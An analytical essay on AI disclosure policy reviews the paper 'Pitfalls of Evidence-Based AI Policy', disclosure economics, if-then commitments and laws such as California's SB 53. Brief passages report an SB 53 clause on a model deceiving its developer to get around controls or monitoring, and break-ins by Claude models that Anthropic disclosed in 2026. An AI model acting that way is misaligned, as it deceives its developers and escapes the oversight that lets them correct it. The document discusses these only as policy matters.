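"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" takes its legal precedent from *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), a California Court of Appeal case about a car accident. In May 1972 a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a Californian freeway, another car hit it from behind, and it burst into flames. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. According to the court, Ford knew that impacts at 21 miles per hour had punctured the fuel tank in its own crash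 tests, and that changes costing $15.30 per car would make the tank safe in a rear-end collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour. Harley Copp, who had run the crash tests, testified that top managers knew of the danger and went ahead to save money, and two internal reports supported his account. The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. The appeal court upheld the reduced award, finding substantial evidence of "conscious disregard" for the probability of injury.

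The case does show how internal documents can hurt a company in court. But the judgment also records, though the paper does not mention it, that Ford ran the crash tests partly to find out whether the Pinto would meet a proposed federal limit on fuel leaks, and that both internal reports dealt with that proposal. This is more useful to Casper's group, because it shows that a proposed rule helped to produce the evidence. The rule was substantive, since it would have kept leaky cars off the market. Substantive rules can therefore bring out information too, and the two categories differ less in this respect than the paper suggests.

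Ford sold the car despite having records of the danger, so writing a danger down is not enough to make a company careful. The 7D effect depends on outsiders being able to read the records before anyone gets hurt.

These two reports are easy to confuse with the more famous "Pinto memo". According to the trade publication WardsAuto, Schwartz's article in the *Rutgers Law Review* established that the memo was about rollovers of American vehicles in general. The memo was intended for federal regulators, who themselves put a value on human life.

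Experimental evidence supports the lawyers' advice to keep quiet. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, presented almost 500 people eligible for jury service with a car accident case. The versions differed in whether and how the company had analysed the risk. People awarded punitive damages more often when the company had weighed the risk against the cost of preventing it. Viscusi reports that even a sound analysis did not make such damages less likely. Companies that had set a higher value on a life faced higher awards, because jurors used that value as a starting point. The cases were hypothetical and about cars, and a real jury hears arguments from both sides, but the results suggest that a company might suffer for keeping the records that Casper's group wants. Rule 12 might help a careful developer here by letting it show the court that its competitors had done less.

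### Empty documents and missing tests

A developer could comply with several of the rules by filing documents that contain nothing useful. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a study of AI in legal work, mentions a law firm whose written policy required lawyers to verify an AI tool's output independently. A lawyer still filed documents containing material the tool had made up. The policy had not specified how much checking was necessary. The study does not discuss Casper's paper and concerns users of AI rather than developers, but a developer's plan for reducing risks could easily be as vague.

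Casper and colleagues rely on rules 11 and 12 to keep the paperwork from becoming "perfunctory". This only works if the people reading a risk assessment can tell when it is superficial, which is a good argument for the public institute in rule 1. Mandatory reports also risk information capture, because the company supplies most of what the regulator reads and could bury a warning in technical detail.

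Mandatory disclosure could discourage companies from looking for dangers. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) analyses an economic model in which firms can acquire information about the risks of their products. In this model, mandatory disclosure leads to better use of the information firms have, but firms acquire less of it because they can no longer stay silent about bad findings. Society may therefore be better off with voluntary disclosure.

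In a working-paper version, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) find the same problem when firms are liable only for negligence. But under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm however careful it was, it gains nothing by hiding what it knows, and the two disclosure rules have the same effect.

In the worked example, a firm that searches less thoroughly for dangers lowers *d*, the chance that reports reveal a real danger. The obvious remedy is to require firms to search as well as report. Rules 4 and 5 do require risk assessments, but neither specifies how thorough they must be. Rule 5 also requires the outside assessor to report its methods and the access it had, so readers can at least see when a test was superficial. Anthropic's overlooked incident of January 2026 suggests that companies may also need a duty to search the records they already have.

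### Burden, the slippery slope and rules that go further

Casper and colleagues respond to the complaint that fifteen rules are too many by arguing that paperwork is generally a far lighter burden than substantive regulation. They add that the most burdensome parts are risk assessments and staged deployments, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do. Staged deployment is not one of the fifteen rules, but it may be left over from the paper's earlier version, which had sixteen.

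This answer is good for those three companies but weaker for smaller developers, and the paper does not estimate what compliance would cost anyone. If the leading companies already do the work, requiring it will also produce less new information. Most of the gain then has to come from publication and outside checks, or from holding companies to promises they would otherwise break. Hiscott, who makes much the same case as the paper without naming it, points out that big technology companies have broken voluntary safety agreements before.

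Companies may also fear that their reports will lead to stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues concede that this can happen. They reply that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that it would be strange to protect a democracy from information about what it consumes. Anyone who has asked for evidence-based policy will find this hard to reject.

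The reply works less well for liability. Rule 12 would give courts a new way to judge a developer careless, and the 7D effect depends on developers worrying about that. More exposure to lawsuits is part of the design, so it is misleading to treat it as an optional later addition. The reply also leaves out that a government could use a register of frontier systems and a list of the computing centres behind them to introduce licensing much faster, whether or not the evidence supported it.

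Casper and colleagues describe all fifteen proposals as process-based and "fully risk-agnostic", meaning that they do not depend on a view about which risks matter. This is doubtful for at least two of them. Rule 13, on content labels, limits what a system may produce, because a watermark, unlike a nutrition label, becomes part of the output. It also targets one risk, deception, and reveals little about what a model can do. Rule 12 affects who pays for harm, and could turn the habits of the most cautious developers into a legal minimum for the rest. Both may be good policy, but a government's uncertainty about the risks would not be enough to justify them.

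### If-then commitments

Reporting rules don't specify what a government should do when a report is alarming. If-then commitments are an attempt to decide this in advance. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argued for them after the veto of SB 1047 but before Casper's paper appeared.

It takes an example from Holden Karnofsky, one of the people who developed the idea. Suppose a model becomes able to stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The developer may then deploy it only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store it so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. Until a model reaches that level, a developer only has to write a plan and test its models regularly, and if none ever does, the restrictions never apply. People who disagree about whether the danger will arrive can therefore still agree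 on the rule.

They may disagree about who should enforce it. Companies could make the commitments voluntarily, or governments could write them and impose them on everyone. *Transformer* prefers a middle option, which it also finds in SB 1047, where companies write their own commitments and the law makes them comply. The article cites reports of rushed safety testing at OpenAI as a reason not to rely on promises. But it argues that governments should not fix the details yet, because nobody knows well enough which capabilities to look for or how to test for them.

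That weakness also affects the trigger, because a developer that faces restrictions once a test shows a dangerous capability has a reason to test less thoroughly, much like the firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model. The trigger's wording also matters. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need for them. A commitment that required proof of danger might have left the model without them.

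### The case for a high standard

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest case for demanding good evidence before restricting AI. They would object to the first number in the worked example. They argue that we lack both past cases of AI catastrophe and a precise model of the risk like the rules that let a poker player calculate the odds. A figure like 10% is therefore somebody's personal judgment, and such judgments often differ by orders of magnitude.

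They also make an argument from liberty that does not depend on numbers. In a liberal democracy, they write, the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, many of the scholars who opposed SB 1047 did so because they found the justification unconvincing and thought the government was overstepping its authority.

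Neither argument applies strongly to reporting. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, adverse event reports and whistleblower protections, which they expect to help however AI develops. They also call for "evidence-seeking policies" and suggest a few, partly because the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, relies on news reports and so misses failures that journalists do not cover. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Casper's paper in a note but do not discuss its argument or its fifteen rules.

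A year later, Kapoor and Narayanan returned to restrictions in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which answers an essay by Derek Thompson and does not discuss Casper's paper. They propose that an intervention should need stronger justification the more it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They also make their own slippery-slope argument, that because openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, a government that wants to keep dangerous capabilities scarce will have to keep tightening its controls. They would rather invest in resilience, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals defend their computers.

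An ordinary law requiring incident reports would score low on all three features, and Kapoor and Narayanan again support transparency and auditing. They might disagree with Casper's group mainly about limits on releasing models. The argument from liberty is probably the hardest for advocates of such limits to answer, because better estimates would not settle it.

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the effective altruism movement's forum, sets a stricter standard, counting only high-quality research that other studies have corroborated as evidence. It criticises the International AI Safety Report's "evidence dilemma" and does not mention Casper's paper. A developer's own risk assessment would rarely meet this standard, so many of the fifteen rules would produce documents that a government could not act on, much like the case in the worked example where reports only add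 cost. The post does accept preparing for hypothetical AI threats as part of a country's general emergency planning, because this costs little and also helps in other crises.

One commenter replied that keeping the status quo is also a decision, and that someone has to make it on whatever information there is. The post's author answered that the real alternative to acting on AI without evidence is to spend the money on another cause with evidence behind it. This makes sense for a charity with a fixed budget, but a legislature that decides against requiring incident reports frees up little money for anything else.

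## Which of the fifteen proposed rules have governments adopted, and what have they yielded?

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions against their fifteen rules and found large differences. These are the totals:

| Jurisdiction | Yes | Partly | Partly, but only proposed | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
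| Brazil | 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| USA | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| UK | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

Canada, the USA and the UK each had a single "yes", for a public AI institute, which is the rule that requires the least of developers. Only the EU required monitoring reports after release. None of these governments let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors, although the 7D effect depends heavily on such comparisons.

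Even these totals were too high. The paper lists Brazil's Bill 2338 as enacted in December 2024, but only the Senate had passed it by then, so Brazil's six marks should have been "proposed". Canada's four proposals came from the AI and Data Act, which had lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. The two American proposals came from a reporting rule that the Department of Commerce had drafted under an executive order from President Biden, and President Trump had already revoked that order.

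The paper also gave a full "yes" to laws that had passed but did not yet apply. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect six months after the paper appeared, and South Korea's law took effect almost a year after. Most of the rules marked "yes" outside China therefore could not have produced any evidence by February 2025.

### The laws that followed

Several of these laws have since taken effect, and two American states have passed their own.

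| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | In force, applied since August 2025 | Document their models and, for the most capable ones, notify the European Commission, assess risks and report serious incidents |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published July 2025 | Follow detailed commitments as a way of showing that they comply with the Act |
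| China's labelling measures | In force since September 2025 | Mark AI-generated content with visible labels and hidden metadata |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | Assess and reduce the risks of the largest models, and label generated content |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks and model reports, and report serious incidents to the state |
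| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, duties begin January 2027 | Publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours |

The EU still has the broadest set of duties, but much of the information it collects does not reach the public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that the AI Act requires public information about training data and copyright policy, while disclosures on matters such as risk mitigation go to governments and to companies that build on the model. Those disclosures are enough for a regulator to learn about a danger, but they are less useful to journalists and academics.

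### From the veto to SB 53

California is the best example of how the paper's ideas fared in practice, because the state rejected a broad AI bill and then passed a narrow one made up mostly of disclosure requirements.

Newsom asked for *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. Bommasani worked on it with three other signatories of the 2024 statement. Fei-Fei Li was one of three co-leads, and Percy Liang and Dawn Song were senior advisers. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, reviewed the draft.

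The report's final version, from June 2025, recommends "evidence-generating policy" and cites Casper's paper twice for this idea (reference 31), each time beside an article by Bommasani and others. The citations do not show that the paper changed any of the report's recommendations. Several of the report's writers had already called for incident reports and more transparency in 2024, before the paper existed.

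The report covers incident reporting in more practical detail than the paper. It recommends requiring developers to report incidents and allowing users to report them too. The definition of an incident would start narrow and widen as reports came in, since systems that began too broadly have sometimes buried the important cases. The report also warns that reporting rates can be low even when reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines, and that somebody has to read the reports. The US cybersecurity agency expected its mandatory reporting scheme to cost billions of dollars over ten years. Casper and colleagues discuss the burden on developers, but governments that adopt their proposals also need to budget for analysts.

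Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the paper or the report came out. By September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) described the bill as an attempt to "implement the report's recommendations", and the law names the report in its opening findings. The report's influence on SB 53 is therefore well documented, while any influence the paper had was indirect.

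Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The copy of the law in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) contains no ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. This fits the paper's claim that a government can adopt reporting rules while people still disagree about restrictions.

SB 53 does have some substance, though, because it requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. *Transformer* favoured this arrangement for if-then commitments.

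### What the law includes and what it lost

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on frontier model developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Their frameworks must explain how they test for and mitigate catastrophic risk and how they protect unreleased models from theft. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Smaller developers of frontier models only have to publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses.

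On the paper's scale, SB 53 fully adopts four of the fifteen rules: internal risk assessments, plans to reduce risk, security measures and incident reports. It partly adopts four more, on basic information about models, outside assessment, access to documents and whistleblowers. The other seven are missing. One of these is registration, which Casper and colleagues had used as their main example of a rule with almost no downside. (Another, on labels for AI-generated content, is the subject of a separate Californian law.)

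The paper proposed risk-agnostic rules, but SB 53 is almost entirely about catastrophes. To count as catastrophic under the law, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The law requires nothing of developers on discrimination, for which Lofgren had considered the evidence much stronger.

Opponents got the bill cut back considerably before it passed. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53*, describes an amendment that followed the report's advice on outside assessment by requiring annual independent audits from 2030. The legislature later dropped the audits, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, made risk assessments of internally used models confidential, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum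 is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face all the bill's duties.

Business groups opposed the bill even though it dealt only with documentation. The committee lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and three more business associations that would oppose the bill unless it changed. Anthropic supported it. Casper and colleagues expected disclosure duties to be an easy first step because they cost little, but companies' willingness to accept them may depend more on what the documents could reveal than on cost.

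In one important cut, the legislature narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to cases that "actually result in harm". Under the final text, the theft or loss of control of a frontier model is reportable only if it leads to death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

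SB 53 probably did not require a report on any of the break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, unless the deception clause applied. Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries, and nothing close to $1 billion of damage. A government that hoped to act before a disaster would want to hear about such near misses. The California report did advise starting with a narrow definition, but SB 53's definition leaves out most of the early evidence and comes close to counting only observed harm.

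### Models below the threshold

When Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds for registration, they consider the burden of unnecessary paperwork but not the consequences of missing a model the government needs to know about.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic gave a good reason to worry about this. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), presented data on how the company's models had improved. Anthropic also revealed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

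SB 53 counts the computing power used in a model's original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes. If Anthropic's figure left out reinforcement learning, it would be little help in judging whether the law covers the company's models. An Anthropic co-founder clarified that the figure includes it, according to a discussion on the forum LessWrong begun by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. For models built on earlier ones, SB 53 also counts the earlier training, and it is unclear whether Anthropic did. Most of the 2026 Claude models nevertheless seem to fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model.

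SB 53 probably covers Anthropic, since a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, a participant in the LessWrong discussion, guesses that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, are above it. But developers must publish model reports and report incidents only for models above the threshold. For other models, the law only "encourages" incident reports. Anthropic publishes safety reports with its models anyway, though it could stop doing so for models below the threshold without breaking this law.

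The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, and the count includes fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would meet the EU's definition but not California's. The EU can also cover models below its threshold. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the regulator may consider other criteria, such as test results or the number of users, and a scientific panel can alert it to models the threshold has missed.

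A fixed threshold also gets weaker as training methods improve. Nesov offers a rough illustration, based on guesses about Anthropic's models. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and methods discovered since then make training three times as efficient. A developer could now build an equally capable model with

3 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3 = 10²⁶ operations,

which is exactly at California's line. SB 53 covers only models above it, so the new model would be exempt, although it could do everything the old one could.

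Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs on its own can miss capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that relying on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

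Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. That would be far too many to license individually, but registering them seems manageable. A lower threshold would cover even more models. But if unnecessary paperwork does as little harm as *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues, a government should set the threshold for registration low and keep the demanding duties for models that turn out to be dangerous.

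This is close to what specialists had recommended. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that governments should use training compute to identify potentially risky models, then use tests and risk assessments to decide what precautions are appropriate. The California report also advises against using training compute alone. SB 53 combines it only with the developer's revenue, which doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. An earlier version of the bill covered some models below the compute threshold and allowed the attorney general to adjust which developers it applied to. The legislature removed both provisions, according to the Assembly committee. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

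Developers usually keep their training computation secret, so outsiders cannot check which models SB 53 covers. The California report mentions an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, so many did nothing. Anthropic's figures became public only because the company chose to release them, eleven months after SB 53 took effect. If California had adopted the paper's ninth rule, on documenting computing resources, the state might have noticed the gap much earlier.

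### What the rules have produced

The most visible products of SB 53 are the safety frameworks and model reports that it requires developers to publish. It is hard to say how much of this is new. According to the law's own findings, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, and a developer can meet the model-reporting requirement with the kind of safety document that many already issued. But a large developer now breaks the law if it departs from its framework, or if it makes a materially false statement about following it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

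Governments could learn more from the incident reports, but the public cannot see them because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. The office must produce anonymised, aggregated summaries every year, starting in January 2027. Until then, SB 53 gives outsiders no way to find out how many incidents developers have reported, or whether a report has changed anyone's decision.

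The same secrecy weakens the 7D effect, which depends on outsiders reading the records. In California, the public can read the frameworks and the summaries, but the incident reports and the assessments of internally used models go to a few officials. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full version for five years.

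Companies have also volunteered some important information that no law in California required. OpenAI published a record of how well its successive models predict text after the first stage of training, and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's. Anthropic reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* how much of its AI research is now done by AI systems, how well it oversees their actions, and how it divides its computing power.

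Voluntary disclosure counts against the strongest form of the paper's argument, that evidence stays hidden until a government demands it. However, companies that disclose voluntarily choose what to reveal and when. Anthropic has published where it stands relative to the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but a regulator cannot learn from that where its competitors stand.

When disclosure is voluntary, a company can also keep an outside assessor from publishing important evidence. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe some of what was missing.

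Anthropic's reason is plausible, since publishing the details could speed up the research that worries people. But a regulator would still help here. The paper's eleventh rule would give the authorities the unredacted document. SB 53 is weaker on this point, requiring a large developer to send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. The summary is confidential, so the public learns nothing from it, and an official who reads it may learn less than METR did.
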